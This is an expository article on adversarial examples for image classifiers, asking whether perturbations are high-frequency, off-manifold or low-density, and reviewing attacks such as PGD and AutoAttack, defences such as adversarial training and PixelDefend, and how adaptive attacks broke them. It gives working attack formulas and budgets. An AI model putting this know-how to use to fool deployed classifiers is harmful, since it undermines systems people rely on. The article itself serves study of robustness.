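# Do adversarial examples lie in high-frequency, low-density regions, and what does that have to do with long-tailed data?

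## Frequency, probability and long tails in images

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it. The change is called the perturbation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found an adversarial example close to every sample they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of photographs, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered copy an ostrich, though the copies look the same as the originals to a person.

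These perturbations cause errors because of their direction rather than their size. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, an average change of about 0.06 per pixel made a small network with two hidden layers misclassify every digit. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused the same network no errors. Researchers still disagree about why these harmful directions exist.

Some explanations of adversarial examples hold that the perturbation moves an image into a region where natural images rarely occur, mainly by altering fine detail. On this view, networks learn fine detail badly, much as they learn rare classes badly. These explanations draw on signal processing, probability and work on unbalanced data, whose terms overlap enough to cause confusion.

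### Attack and defence

Suppose a classifier correctly assigns an image x to class c. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) count another image z as adversarial if the classifier assigns z to a different class, z lies within a distance ε of x, and z is a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. The limit ε, called the perturbation budget, defines how slight the change must be. Distance is most often the largest change to any single pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), and sometimes the Euclidean length of the whole change ($\ell_2$).

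For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file. For the larger photographs of ImageNet it is 4/255. These small changes to individual values add up across an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 that the standard $\ell_2$ test allows.

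The most common way to search inside the budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. An attacker starts from the image, or from a random point near it, and computes the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gets the true label y more wrong. The gradient of the loss tells the attacker, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise the loss. The attacker moves every value by a fixed amount α in the harmful direction, then pulls back any value that has left the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this step:

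$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, sgn keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, and Π pulls the result back within the budget. With a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2, a pixel value whose gradient stays positive rises by 2 levels in each of the first four steps and then stays at the limit.

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can test every such perturbation, so researchers report the share that the model still classifies correctly under a particular attack. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this figure is only an upper bound on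 robust accuracy, because a better attack might still succeed.

Plain PGD can greatly overestimate robust accuracy. If a network puts nearly all its probability on one class, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero and gives the attack no direction to move in. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to avoid failures like this. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, another gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which queries the model without using gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published models and lowered the measured robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. They proposed it as a minimal test for new defences, and it is now the standard test.

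The main defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replace each image by its worst version within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner loop uses PGD to search for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most for the current weights. The outer loop then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those perturbed images. Old perturbations may not work on the updated network, so the inner loop runs PGD again the next time the same image comes up. PGD finds only approximate maxima, while the theorem that would justify the outer step assumes exact maxima and a smoother network than those in use. In practice, the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily.

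Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with seven PGD steps in the inner loop. It reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a twenty-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. An ordinarily trained network of the same kind reached 95.2% on clean images. Results have since improved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended models with ordinary ones, and the most robust defended model on CIFAR-10 reaches 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack at the same limit. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images.

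### An image as a sum of waves

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a grid of brightness values as a sum of waves. Each wave has a strength and a spatial frequency, which is how fast brightness rises and falls across the picture. The inverse transform recovers the original pixels exactly.

A row of four pixels with brightness 110, 90, 110, 90 is the sum of a flat row (100, 100, 100, 100) and an alternation (+10, −10, +10, −10). The flat part has frequency zero, and the alternation has the highest frequency that four pixels can represent. If the energy of a row is the sum of its squared values, the whole row has an energy of 40,400. The flat part accounts for 40,000 of this and the alternation for 400, or about 1%. A power spectrum breaks down the energy of a whole image by frequency in the same way.

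Suppose each pixel in the row can change by at most 8 levels. Raising all four pixels by 8 increases the energy of the flat part by about 17%. Adding +8, −8, +8, −8 instead more than triples the energy of the alternation, from 400 to 1,296, even though both perturbations are the same size under either norm.

Much of the work on adversarial examples uses a close relative, the discrete cosine transform, which is also the basis of JPEG compression. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, give it for a row of N pixels as

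$$g[k] = \lambda_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N}$$

with $\lambda_0 = \sqrt{1/N}$ and $\lambda_k = \sqrt{2/N}$ for every other k. The index k runs from 0, the flat part, to N − 1, the fastest cosine. For the row above, the flat part again has 40,000 units. The alternation, however, no longer fits a single slot: about 85% of its energy goes to the fastest cosine and 15% to the slowest one that is not flat. So the two transforms can disagree a little about what is fast, and a claim about "high frequencies" needs a transform and a cut-off before anyone can check it. Maiya and colleagues use 64 cosine frequencies, and they call numbers 0 to 32 low and 33 to 63 high.

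In a full image the waves run in two dimensions. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) follows the usual interpretation, in which low frequencies correspond to smooth backgrounds and areas of even colour, and high frequencies to edges, texture and noise.

### The probability of an image

A CIFAR-10 image is also a point in a space with 3,072 axes, one for each of its values. A probability density p(x) over that space describes how densely natural images are packed around each point. The chance that a randomly chosen photograph falls in a small region is roughly the density there times the region's volume. In a low-density region, natural images are sparse. Such regions take up an enormous amount of the space. The number of possible CIFAR-sized images has about 7,400 digits, and nearly all of those images look like television static.

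Under the manifold hypothesis, a common idealisation, natural images lie on or near a set of much lower dimension than the space around it, like a curled sheet of paper in a three-dimensional room. This set is called the data manifold, and "off-manifold" means away from it. Salvatore and colleagues estimated the dimension of the natural images in a single CIFAR-10 class at about 10 by one method and about 20 by another, and the method that gave 20 tends to underestimate. If the true figure is anywhere near these, changing an image in almost any direction moves it off the manifold, whether or not the change is adversarial.

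*Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (2025) casts doubt on the idea that images lie on one thin sheet. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli fitted a density model to ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They found that the density spreads in every direction over a non-negligible distance around some images, but is lower-dimensional around others, even at scales finer than one brightness level. The local dimension depends on the image's content and the scale at which it is measured.

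The true density of an image can only be estimated from samples, and CIFAR-10 has just 50,000 training images for a space of 3,072 dimensions. A density must also be scaled so that it integrates to one over the whole space, and that integral can't be computed directly. Guth and colleagues avoid computing it by training a network on images with added noise. At very high noise the distribution is close to a Gaussian, whose normalizing constant is known, and a consistency condition between neighbouring noise levels then fixes the constant at lower noise levels, down to clean images. Two networks trained on separate parts of the data gave nearly identical log probabilities, which is good evidence that the estimates are stable, though two networks of the same design could share an error.

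A perfect density model would still leave "improbable" open to interpretation. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the fact that density depends on how one writes the data down. If f is an invertible re-encoding of the image x, then

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

If the brightness of one pixel is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its density is 1 everywhere. If we store the square of the brightness instead, a pixel with original brightness 0.1 has density 5 and one with original brightness 0.9 has density about 0.56, although the picture is the same. Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak conditions, some re-encoding makes the density constant, so no image lies in a low-density region. "Low density" is therefore shorthand for "low under a particular model, in pixel coordinates".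 Pixel coordinates are a fairly natural choice for adversarial examples, since the limit on the perturbation's size is also defined in them.

Natural images can also have low density. In the model of Guth and colleagues, the log probabilities of real photographs vary widely, from high for sparse images to low for densely textured ones. A log probability that is unusually low for a picture of a clear sky may be normal for a picture of gravel.

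### Three kinds of long tail

A distribution has a long tail when a few items make up most of the total and many others share the rest. The debate about adversarial examples involves three such distributions, and people easily confuse them.

Within one image, energy has a long tail across frequencies. A few low-frequency bands hold most of the energy, which falls off roughly as a power of the frequency. *Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components* (2019) shows this concentration at low frequencies in an average over 5,000 clean images. The high-frequency tail is fine detail, which practically every photograph has.

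A data set can have a long tail of classes, where a few head classes have most of the training images and many tail classes have few. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. If the largest class has 5,000 images of dogs and the smallest has 50 images of otters, the ratio is 100. CIFAR-10's classes are all the same size, so researchers who want to use it to study this kind of tail first have to remove images.

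Even when classes are the same size, a class can have its own tail of unusual examples. Most of the cats may sit facing the camera, for instance, while a single hairless cat is photographed from above. Such an image has few neighbours in the training set, which is close to saying that it has low density, but "density" in this sense often doesn't mean p(x). In *It Is All About Data*, a survey of 77 papers, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) use "density" to mean how close together the samples of a class lie. They report that denser classes tend to have higher robust accuracy and that adversarial examples are commonly found in low-density regions, and they suggest that these regions contain too few samples to characterise them.

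High frequency, low density and long tails are different kinds of scarcity, though people are tempted to merge them because each seems to leave a network with little to learn from. A rare class, or a rare kind of cat, is missing from most training images, while high frequencies are present in nearly all of them, but faintly. Taking more pictures of otters can fill out a rare otter class, but the new pictures will still have most of their energy at low frequencies, as the old ones do.

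The initial account therefore combines three separate claims: that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency, that perturbed images are improbable, and that rarity causes the vulnerability. Even the claim about frequency depends on what the perturbations are compared with. The PGD perturbations in *Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components* had their energy spread almost evenly over frequencies. This is a larger share of high-frequency energy than a typical photograph has, but the perturbations' energy is not concentrated at high frequencies.

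Each of these claims can be true without the others. A gradual change in shading across a picture contains almost no high frequencies, but may still result in an image that no camera would produce. Random noise also makes an image of a digit improbable, but the small network of Szegedy and colleagues classified every noisy digit correctly, so an image can be improbable without being adversarial. And images of otters might be easier to attack than images of dogs because the network was trained on fewer of them, regardless of which frequencies the attack uses.

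## The view that adversarial examples lie where natural images are improbable

Classifiers learn from natural images and are usually tested on more of them, so neither training nor testing constrains what they do with images that no camera would produce. If a small perturbation can turn a natural image into one of these, a classifier can score well on the test and still misclassify images very close to each test image.

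Szegedy and colleagues offered an early version of this idea. They described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit, and compared them to the rational numbers. There are rationals arbitrarily close to every point on the number line, yet a number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability one. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrated the comparison with a classifier that separates positive numbers from negative ones, getting every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. It makes no mistakes on randomly drawn test numbers, but there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to each of them.

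Szegedy and colleagues conjectured that the pockets have low probability. They did not estimate any densities, and they wrote that they had no deep understanding of how often adversarial examples appear. Tanay and Griffin objected that the comparison doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange decision rule.

The comparison with rational numbers also doesn't imply that p(x) is low at adversarial examples. Under a bell curve, the density at 0.5 is almost the same as at the irrational numbers right next to it. The rationals have probability zero because their total length is zero. Pockets in image space could likewise be rare only because they are small. Researchers can test separately, with a density model, whether the perturbed image itself has low density.

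### Scoring attacked images with a density model

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, ran this test on CIFAR-10. They used PixelCNN, a generative model that goes through an image value by value and gives each one a probability based on the values before it. The probability of the whole image is the product:

$$p_{\text{CNN}}(X) = \prod_i p_{\text{CNN}}(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

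PixelCNN was trained only on clean images, without information about the attacks or the classifier. It typically assigned adversarial examples likelihoods several orders of magnitude lower than those of clean images. This difference is less dramatic than it sounds, because an image's likelihood is the product of the probabilities of its 3,072 values. If encoding each value takes just 0.01 bits more, the likelihood falls by a factor of nearly two billion.

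A rank is easier to interpret. For a new image X′, Song and colleagues counted the training images that PixelCNN considers no more probable than X′. If there are T of these among N training images, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}$$

With 50,000 training images, an image that ranks above only 499 of them gets a p-value of about 0.01. If new images come from the same distribution as the training images, their p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The p-values of clean test images were very nearly evenly spread, but those of images attacked with a budget of 8/255 were not. The deviation was clearest for attacks that make larger changes, such as PGD, but it was still significant for DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

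Song and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples fool classifiers mainly because of covariate shift, meaning that test inputs come from a different distribution than training inputs. They compared this to training a network on handwritten digits and testing it on photographed house numbers. Classifiers trained on the same images lack examples from the same regions, which would also explain why one adversarial example often fools several networks.

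Random noise is a problem for this explanation because it makes images improbable but causes few additional errors. Song and colleagues measured probability in bits per value, where more bits mean a less probable image and the average CIFAR-10 test image needs about 3.0. Only 175 of 10,000 clean test images needed more than 4.5 bits, but 9,874 did after random noise of up to 8 levels was added. The classifier still got 87.3% of the noisy images right, compared with 92.0% of the clean ones and none of those altered by a PGD-type attack with the same limit.

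They replied by constructing a second classifier that copies the first on any image below 4.5 bits and guesses at random on the rest. They calculate that it would be about 90.6% accurate on clean images and 11.0% accurate on noisy ones. The two classifiers are nearly equal on natural images, but only the first is robust to noise, so its robustness can't come from the natural images. It must come from the network's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some functions over others. I think the most defensible form of the view is that low density leads to errors only indirectly, by taking away the training examples that would have prevented them.

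If adversarial examples fool a classifier because they lie outside the high-density region, moving them back should restore the correct prediction. PixelDefend, the defence proposed by Song and colleagues, replaces each pixel value in turn with the one within 16 levels of the original to which PixelCNN assigns the highest probability. For an ordinary network attacked at 8/255, this raised accuracy under the strongest attack they tried from 0% to 46%, while clean accuracy fell from 92% to 85%. However, those attacks targeted only the classifier. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked the defence and the classifier together in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and accuracy fell to 9%.

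### Measuring the distance from the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured the direction in which a perturbation moves an image away from the data, which a density score doesn't show. Nobody knows the true manifold of natural images, so they built a data set, FONTS, whose manifold they knew. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. For a given letter and typeface, six numbers determine the image.

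They attacked classifiers with PGD, using a large budget of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. For each adversarial example $\tilde x$ they then searched over the six numbers for the closest image on the manifold, written $\pi(\tilde x)$. This was almost always the image from which the attack had started. The distance to the manifold was therefore about the same as the length of the perturbation:

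$$\|\tilde x - \pi(\tilde x)\|_2 \approx \|\tilde x - x\|_2 = \|\delta\|_2$$

A perturbation that leaves the manifold at nearly a right angle would produce this result. Stutz and colleagues found the same when they repeated the measurement on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. There they had to approximate the manifold near each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours.

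But a random perturbation would also move an image almost straight off the manifold. These images have 784 pixels, and a random direction in 784 dimensions has only about 9% of its length inside a given six-dimensional space and about 25% inside a 50-dimensional one. The perturbation's distance from the manifold would be over 99% of its length in the first case and about 97% in the second. The measurement is good evidence that adversarial examples are off the manifold, but it doesn't show that being off the manifold distinguishes them from noise.

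Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why gradient attacks in particular should leave at a right angle. Suppose training has made the loss nearly zero, and so nearly constant, on all the data around x. Let γ(t) be any path along the manifold that passes through x at t = 0. The loss doesn't change along the path, so

$$0 = \frac{d}{dt} L(\gamma(t))\Big|_{t=0} = \nabla L(x) \cdot \gamma'(0)$$

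This holds for every such path, so the gradient has no component along the manifold, and an attack that follows the gradient has to leave it. The argument applies only approximately to real networks, whose loss is never exactly constant. It also doesn't establish the size of the gradient, and a small perturbation can change the class only if the gradient is large.

Another of their results fits this view well. They trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images of letters. More images lowered the test error but barely changed how often attacks succeeded, except with adversarial training. This makes sense if additional images teach a network about the manifold but nothing about the space around it.

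### A boundary that leans over

When Tanay and Griffin wrote, the leading explanation of adversarial examples was linearity. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. If a linear classifier has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε in the worst direction moves the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs.

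Tanay and Griffin replied that the score also grows with the number of inputs, so the ratio between the two stays the same. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 pixels to 200 × 200 and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and the perturbations needed to fool them were equally visible, although the second had over 50 times as many inputs. They also constructed a pair of image classes on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. All the images have noise in the left half, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to use only the right half, so changing its answer requires repainting that half, which changes the image's true class.

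They proposed instead that adversarial examples depend on the angle between the classifier's boundary and the data manifold. The manifold is like a table top with two groups of coins on it, and the boundary is like a wall that separates the groups and extends above and below the table. The vertical is a direction in which the data hardly vary. The wall can lean until it is almost flat and still cross the table along the same line, so every coin stays on the same side of it. But the leaning wall now passes just above one group and just below the other, so a coin needs to move only slightly up or down to cross it.

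The cost of leaning can be worked out if the data follow a normal distribution. Let v be the variance in the direction that separates the classes and $v_z$ the variance in the direction of the lean. If the wall's angle from upright increases from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$, the share of data points that change sides is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\,\tan\theta_2\right) - \arctan\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\,\tan\theta_1\right)\right]$$

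Tanay and Griffin take v = 1 and $v_z = 10^{-6}$ and tilt the boundary from 9° to 81°. Only 0.2% of the points change class, but a typical point's distance to the boundary shrinks about sixfold. Accuracy changes little until the tilt is extreme. At 89.1°, about 2% of the points have changed class, and the distance is about 63 times smaller than at 9°.

This shows that a boundary can lean with little loss of accuracy, but not why training would make it lean. Tanay and Griffin attribute the leaning to overfitting. With little regularisation (a penalty on large weights, for example), a classifier can use low-variance directions to fit stray training points, and they found that stronger regularisation made a linear classifier lean less. Szegedy and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained linear classifiers on handwritten digits with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on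 squared weights. From the weakest setting to the strongest, the average change per pixel needed to fool the classifier rose from 0.062 to 0.14, but test error also rose, from 7.4% to 20%.

Even without overfitting, the most accurate boundary can lean if a low-variance direction contains real information about the class. Tanay and Griffin allow for this in their classification of adversarial examples, which includes kinds that affect even the best linear classifiers and can't be removed without reducing accuracy. This analysis assumes a flat boundary, but a deep network's boundary can curve.

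### A boundary that clings to the data

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe how a curved boundary might end up close to the data everywhere. They picture the boundary as a sheet of soft metal that starts at a random angle to the manifold. In the clinging phase, each misclassified training image gives the sheet a small hammer blow, and most blows push it towards the manifold. After a few passes through the data, the sheet lies almost flat against it. In the slower dimpling phase that follows, the sheet develops shallow dents, downwards under the images of one class and upwards over those of the other, until nearly every image is on the correct side.

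Shallow dents in the decision boundary are enough if the network's output changes quickly perpendicular to the manifold. The network can then answer confidently without the boundary bending sharply between neighbouring images of different classes. This steep gradient makes training easier, but it also lets an attacker cross the boundary with a tiny step. The model also explains why the perturbations look like noise. To make the network classify a cat as guacamole, the attacker moves perpendicular to the manifold on which images of both lie, so the perturbation doesn't need to add any green. A typical perpendicular direction instead changes all the pixels slightly.

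Shamir and colleagues observed both phases directly in small networks trained on points along a line in a plane and on points in a plane in three-dimensional space. For a deep network on CIFAR-10, they could only track the average distance from the test images to the decision boundary. This distance fell rapidly in the first few training passes and then fluctuated without falling further. The result fits the model, but it is a weaker test than the small examples because the distance was already quite small before training and many other accounts of training would also predict an early drop.

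They also attacked trained networks, approximating the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to far fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. They split PGD perturbations into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. In their examples, the perpendicular part alone was almost enough to change the classification. The part along the manifold hardly affected the output but made visual sense. For example, in an attack that changed the classification of an 8 to a 2, it darkened the strokes that close the two loops. PGD restricted to perpendicular directions needed perturbations only slightly larger than those of the unrestricted attack, while PGD restricted to the manifold needed much larger ones.

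Part of this difference comes from the number of dimensions. Shamir and colleagues say that the compressed form of an image typically has 10 to 100 times fewer dimensions than the image. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, an attack confined to that smaller space would need a perturbation about 3 to 10 times as long as an unrestricted one. A gradient that favours directions perpendicular to that space should widen the gap further.

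### Directions that training never touches

In the dimpled manifold model, networks develop steep perpendicular gradients because these help with training. A simpler possibility is that the gradients are present before training starts and training never removes them.

Take two training inputs, (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1, so that all the data lie on the horizontal axis. A linear model computes the score $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and predicts the class from its sign. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-y)^2$, the gradient for the weights is

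$$\nabla_w L = (s - y)\,(x_1, x_2)$$

The second coordinate is 0 for both inputs, so the second entry of the gradient is 0 and $w_2$ never changes. Suppose the weights start at (0.2, 2) and the learning rate is 0.5. Then $w_1$ goes through 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 on its way to 1, while $w_2$ stays at 2. The trained model classifies both inputs correctly, and its boundary is $x_1 + 2x_2 = 0$. From (1, 0), the boundary is 1 unit away along the horizontal axis but only half a unit straight down. The nearest point on it is (0.8, −0.4), about 0.45 away, and the step to that point is mostly vertical.

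The starting value of 2 is unrealistically large. Real networks start with small weights, but they have many unused directions. With 3,072 inputs, as in a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/3072, the typical weight starts at only about 0.018. The data are still at +1 and −1 on the first axis, so the other 3,071 inputs are unused. If an attacker shifts each unused input by ε against the sign of its weight, the score changes by about 44ε, so a shift of 0.023, or about 6/255, is enough to bring the score from 1 to 0. Shifts of the same size with random signs mostly cancel and change the score by only about 0.02, so even this very simple model is robust to noise but fragile under attack.

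Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023), study this effect in a network with one hidden layer. Each of its m hidden units computes $\sigma(w_i \cdot x)$, where σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and the output is a sum of these with fixed weights $u_i = \pm 1/\sqrt{m}$. Training changes only the $w_i$, which start from a normal distribution with variance 1/d for d inputs. The data lie in a linear subspace P. For a training input x, the gradient for one unit's weights is

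$$\nabla_{w_i} L = L'\, u_i\, \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot x > 0]\; x$$

where L′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. This is a multiple of x, so it lies inside P. However long training goes on, the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to P keeps its initial value. The perpendicular part of the output's gradient with respect to the input is the sum of these leftovers over the active units:

$$\Pi_{P^\perp} \nabla_x N(x) = \sum_{i:\, w_i \cdot x > 0} u_i\, \Pi_{P^\perp} w_i$$

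If half the units are active and P has far fewer dimensions than the input space, this gradient has length about 0.7. A perturbation of length 1.4 in that direction therefore changes the output by roughly 1. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values around 0.5 has length about 28, so the perturbation is about 5% as long as the image.

Real images don't lie exactly in a subspace. If the second coordinate in the linear example has a small variance v, unrelated to the label, training does shrink $w_2$, multiplying it by 1 − 0.5v per step on average. With v = 0.0001, $w_2$ is still about 61% of its initial value after 10,000 steps. So directions in which the data vary only slightly behave almost like directions in which they don't vary at all.

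The leftover weights should also be easy to remove. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, including those that receive no signal from the data, and starting with smaller weights leaves less to remove. Szegedy and colleagues used weight decay in all their classifiers and still found adversarial examples for each one, although the decay was very weak in the networks with hidden layers.

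Leftover weights can't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks with independent random starting weights have unrelated leftovers, so a perturbation built for one should affect the other about as much as noise does. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. They built perturbations against the first network and scaled them to an average size of 0.1 per pixel. The second network misclassified 43% of the digits with these perturbations added, compared with 2.7% with random noise of the same size. The two networks had no training images in common, so their shared weakness must come from something in both halves of the data or from the networks' design. Shamir and colleagues list transfer as the main problem their model leaves open, and suggest that the common shape of the image manifold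 may help to explain it.

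## The view that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency

Adversarial perturbations contain proportionally much more fine detail than photographs do. Research on spatial frequency starts from this observation and offers two explanations for the weakness that networks share. One is that fine detail helps to predict the label, so networks learn to use it. The other is that the small filters in most image classifiers make them respond to fine detail.

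### Testing a network one wave at a time

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured how sensitive a network is to each spatial frequency. For each position (i, j) on the grid of frequencies, they construct a pattern $U_{i,j}$ that consists of a single wave and has Euclidean length 1. They then add it to a test image X:

$$\tilde X_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

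The number v sets the size of the wave, and r is +1 or −1 at random. In a colour image, they perturb each colour separately. For each wave, they perturb many images, record the share that the network misclassifies, and colour square (i, j) of a chart by that share. The chart, called a Fourier heat map, has the lowest frequency at its centre and the highest frequencies towards its edges.

The CIFAR-10 experiment added waves with an L2 norm of 4 to 1,000 test images. An ordinarily trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The result was the same on ImageNet with a norm of 15.7, where some waves cut accuracy from 76% to below 30%. At a norm of 24, some waves cut it to below 10%, although a person could still recognise the pictures.

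These waves have a length of 4, which is eight times the standard $\ell_2$ budget for CIFAR-10 and changes a typical pixel value by at least 18 brightness levels. But they aren't tailored to the image, so the heat map measures average sensitivity to a large, generic disturbance, while an adversarial attack searches for the worst small one.

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) independently ran a similar test in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*. A single wave limited to 10 levels could change the predicted class of around 40% of images across various architectures, and raising the limit to 20 levels increased this to around 70%. In some of their heat maps, the most harmful waves were in the middle of the frequency range. Both sets of heat maps therefore show sensitivity to a broad range of frequencies, not only high ones.

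### The spectrum of the perturbations

Yin and colleagues also examined real attacks by running PGD on every CIFAR-10 test image. They subtracted the original image from each successful adversarial example and averaged the Fourier spectra of the differences. For the ordinarily trained network, the perturbations were spread evenly over the frequencies, much like those in *Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components*.

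Only about a fifth of the positions on a 32 × 32 frequency grid lie within 8 steps of the centre, which is halfway to the nearest edge. If a perturbation's energy is spread evenly over the grid, about four-fifths of it is therefore at higher frequencies. Yin and colleagues call adversarial perturbations high-frequency only in this sense, relative to photographs.

But Gaussian noise also has an even spectrum, and it does far less damage at the same size. The spectrum shows how strong each wave is, but not how the waves line up with each other and with the image. That alignment must be largely what makes a perturbation adversarial.

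Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, attacked convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and found that the perturbations had little energy at the lowest frequencies and more towards the high ones. The results were similar for two attack methods and several limits on perturbation size. Part of the rise occurs because they add up the energy of all the waves with the same frequency, whatever their orientation, and there are more such waves at higher frequencies. Random noise would therefore also give a rising curve.

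In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested more directly which frequencies cause misclassification. They removed all frequencies above a cut-off from clean and attacked images, then raised the cut-off step by step. When the cut-off was low enough to blur the images heavily, convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 classified clean and attacked images about equally well. As the cut-off rose, accuracy on clean images kept rising, but accuracy on attacked images peaked at about 40% and then fell to zero. In these networks, the middle and high frequencies of the perturbation therefore cause most of the loss in accuracy.

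Yin and colleagues warn against concluding that a filter is a good defence, although researchers have several times proposed JPEG compression for this purpose. The spectrum of a perturbation depends on how the attacker constructs it, and Chen and colleagues' attacks were not designed to survive a filter. The ordinarily trained network is sensitive almost everywhere on the heat map, so an attacker who knows about the filter can search among the frequencies it lets through. *PixelDefend* failed in a similar way once attackers targeted the defence as well as the classifier. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that PGD also worked well against newer models that process images and text, whether it was confined to low frequencies or to high ones.

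### Fine detail that predicts the label

*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposes that networks respond to detail people hardly notice because it helps predict the label. Within a collection of images, some high-frequency patterns correlate with the label in both the training set and the test set. Training a network only to predict labels doesn't penalize it for using these patterns. Using them isn't overfitting, because they improve predictions on new images, but an attacker can alter them without a person noticing.

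Wang and colleagues split each image $x$ into two parts. They take its Fourier transform, keep the frequencies within a radius $r$ of the lowest frequency, and transform back to get the low-frequency part $x_l$. The remaining frequencies give the high-frequency part $x_h$. In eight CIFAR-10 images split at $r = 12$, the low-frequency part looks almost identical to the original, while the high-frequency part is barely visible. Yet a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, classified the high-frequency part correctly and the low-frequency part incorrectly. Wang and colleagues selected these eight images, so we can't infer from them how common such cases are.

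They derive a limit on robustness from cases like these. Suppose a person sees the same object in $x$ and $x_l$, but the network gives them different labels. Then at least one label is wrong. If the perturbation budget is large enough to turn $x$ into $x_l$, the network can't be both accurate and robust on $x$. The argument is valid, but removing all the fine detail may take a larger change than the usual budgets allow. In a typical CIFAR-10 image, removing the high-frequency part fits within the standard $\ell_2$ budget only if that part holds less than about 0.03% of the image's energy.

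Wang and colleagues then trained networks on only one part of each image and tested them on complete images. All the networks learned their training images well, with training accuracy of at least 93%, but their test accuracy differed greatly:

| Radius r of the split | Test accuracy after training on the low-frequency part | Test accuracy after training on the high-frequency part |
|---|---:|---:|
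| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

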